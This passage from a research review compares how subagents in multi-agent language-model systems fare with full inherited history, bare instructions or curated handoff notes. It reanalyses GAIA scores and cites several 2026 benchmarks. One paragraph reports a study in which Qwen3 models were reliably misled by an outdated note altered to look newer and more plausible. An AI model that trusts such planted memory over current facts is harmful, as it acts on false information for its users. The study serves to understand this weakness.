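No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment on models of any size. The closest comparison of the three policies on real tasks is in *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which Hu and Ramachandran cite as evidence for curation. In the AOrchestra system, one model, the orchestrator, only writes subtasks and passes them to subagents. It writes an instruction for each subagent and chooses its context, tools and model. The main experiments use models such as Gemini 3 Flash, which are far more capable than an 8B model.

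In one test, the researchers varied only the context each subagent received on 50 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that often require web searches and several steps. They report a score of 86 when subagents got only an instruction, 84 when they inherited the orchestrator's full context, and 96 when the orchestrator selected and condensed the relevant history. Unlike the curator in the PayPal experiment, the orchestrator was a model without access to the answers.

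The overall scores don't match the results printed beside them for GAIA's three difficulty levels. The percentages for the levels fit 19, 27 and 4 tasks. They imply 42 correct answers out of 50 (84%) with no context, 42 (84%) with full context and 46 (92%) with curated context. Curation's advantage would then be four tasks, which could easily be chance. The tie between the other two policies doesn't show that inheritance had no effect, since a fork may have gained some tasks and lost others, as the 0.6B model did.

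Curated notes have done less well with larger models in tests where the child needs the parent's history. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, take over unfinished work. One part of the benchmark used 739 synthetic tasks in which the model had to continue correctly, for instance by keeping a plan the user had chosen while dropping a region the user had since changed. An older model, GPT-4.1, wrote a structured handoff of facts, commitments and remaining work. All six models met every requirement more often with the full history than with the handoff, by 1.9 to 11.0 percentage points.

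GPT-5.4 also attempted the tasks with a handoff that stated the correct current situation. It met every requirement in 85.3% of tasks, against 57.9% with the full history and 52.1% with GPT-4.1's handoff. This doesn't contradict the PayPal result, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks that depended on the history, whereas every child in the PayPal experiment had sufficient evidence. But the gap between the correct handoff and GPT-4.1's suggests that the 0.948 would fall if a model had to write the useful notes.

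In a companion study, *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave Qwen3 models a current fact, such as a calendar entry for Room B, and an outdated note that named Room A. The 8B model ignored a plain outdated note every time, but followed it every time when the researchers changed it to look newer and more plausible. The larger models read the dates correctly, which made them easier to mislead with a false one. The 8B model did better with the plain note than on the purchases, where it failed 94% of the time, probably because the calendar stated the answer and the purchases required a calculation.

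*STALE* (2026), an independent benchmark, tests whether models can tell that a new observation has implicitly invalidated something they remember. Hu and Ramachandran report that the best model scored 55.2%. Labelling inherited text may not help much. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), agents continued a record of work begun by a different model. When a Claude model took over in the paper's "escalation" runs, a message disclosing the switch did not remove the resulting loss.

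A more decisive test would give current large models a real conversation in its original order, containing a mistake that the parent corrected in some runs and missed in others. It would then compare a fork with a fresh child in both cases. Missed mistakes matter most for reviewers, and the small models did worst on them.
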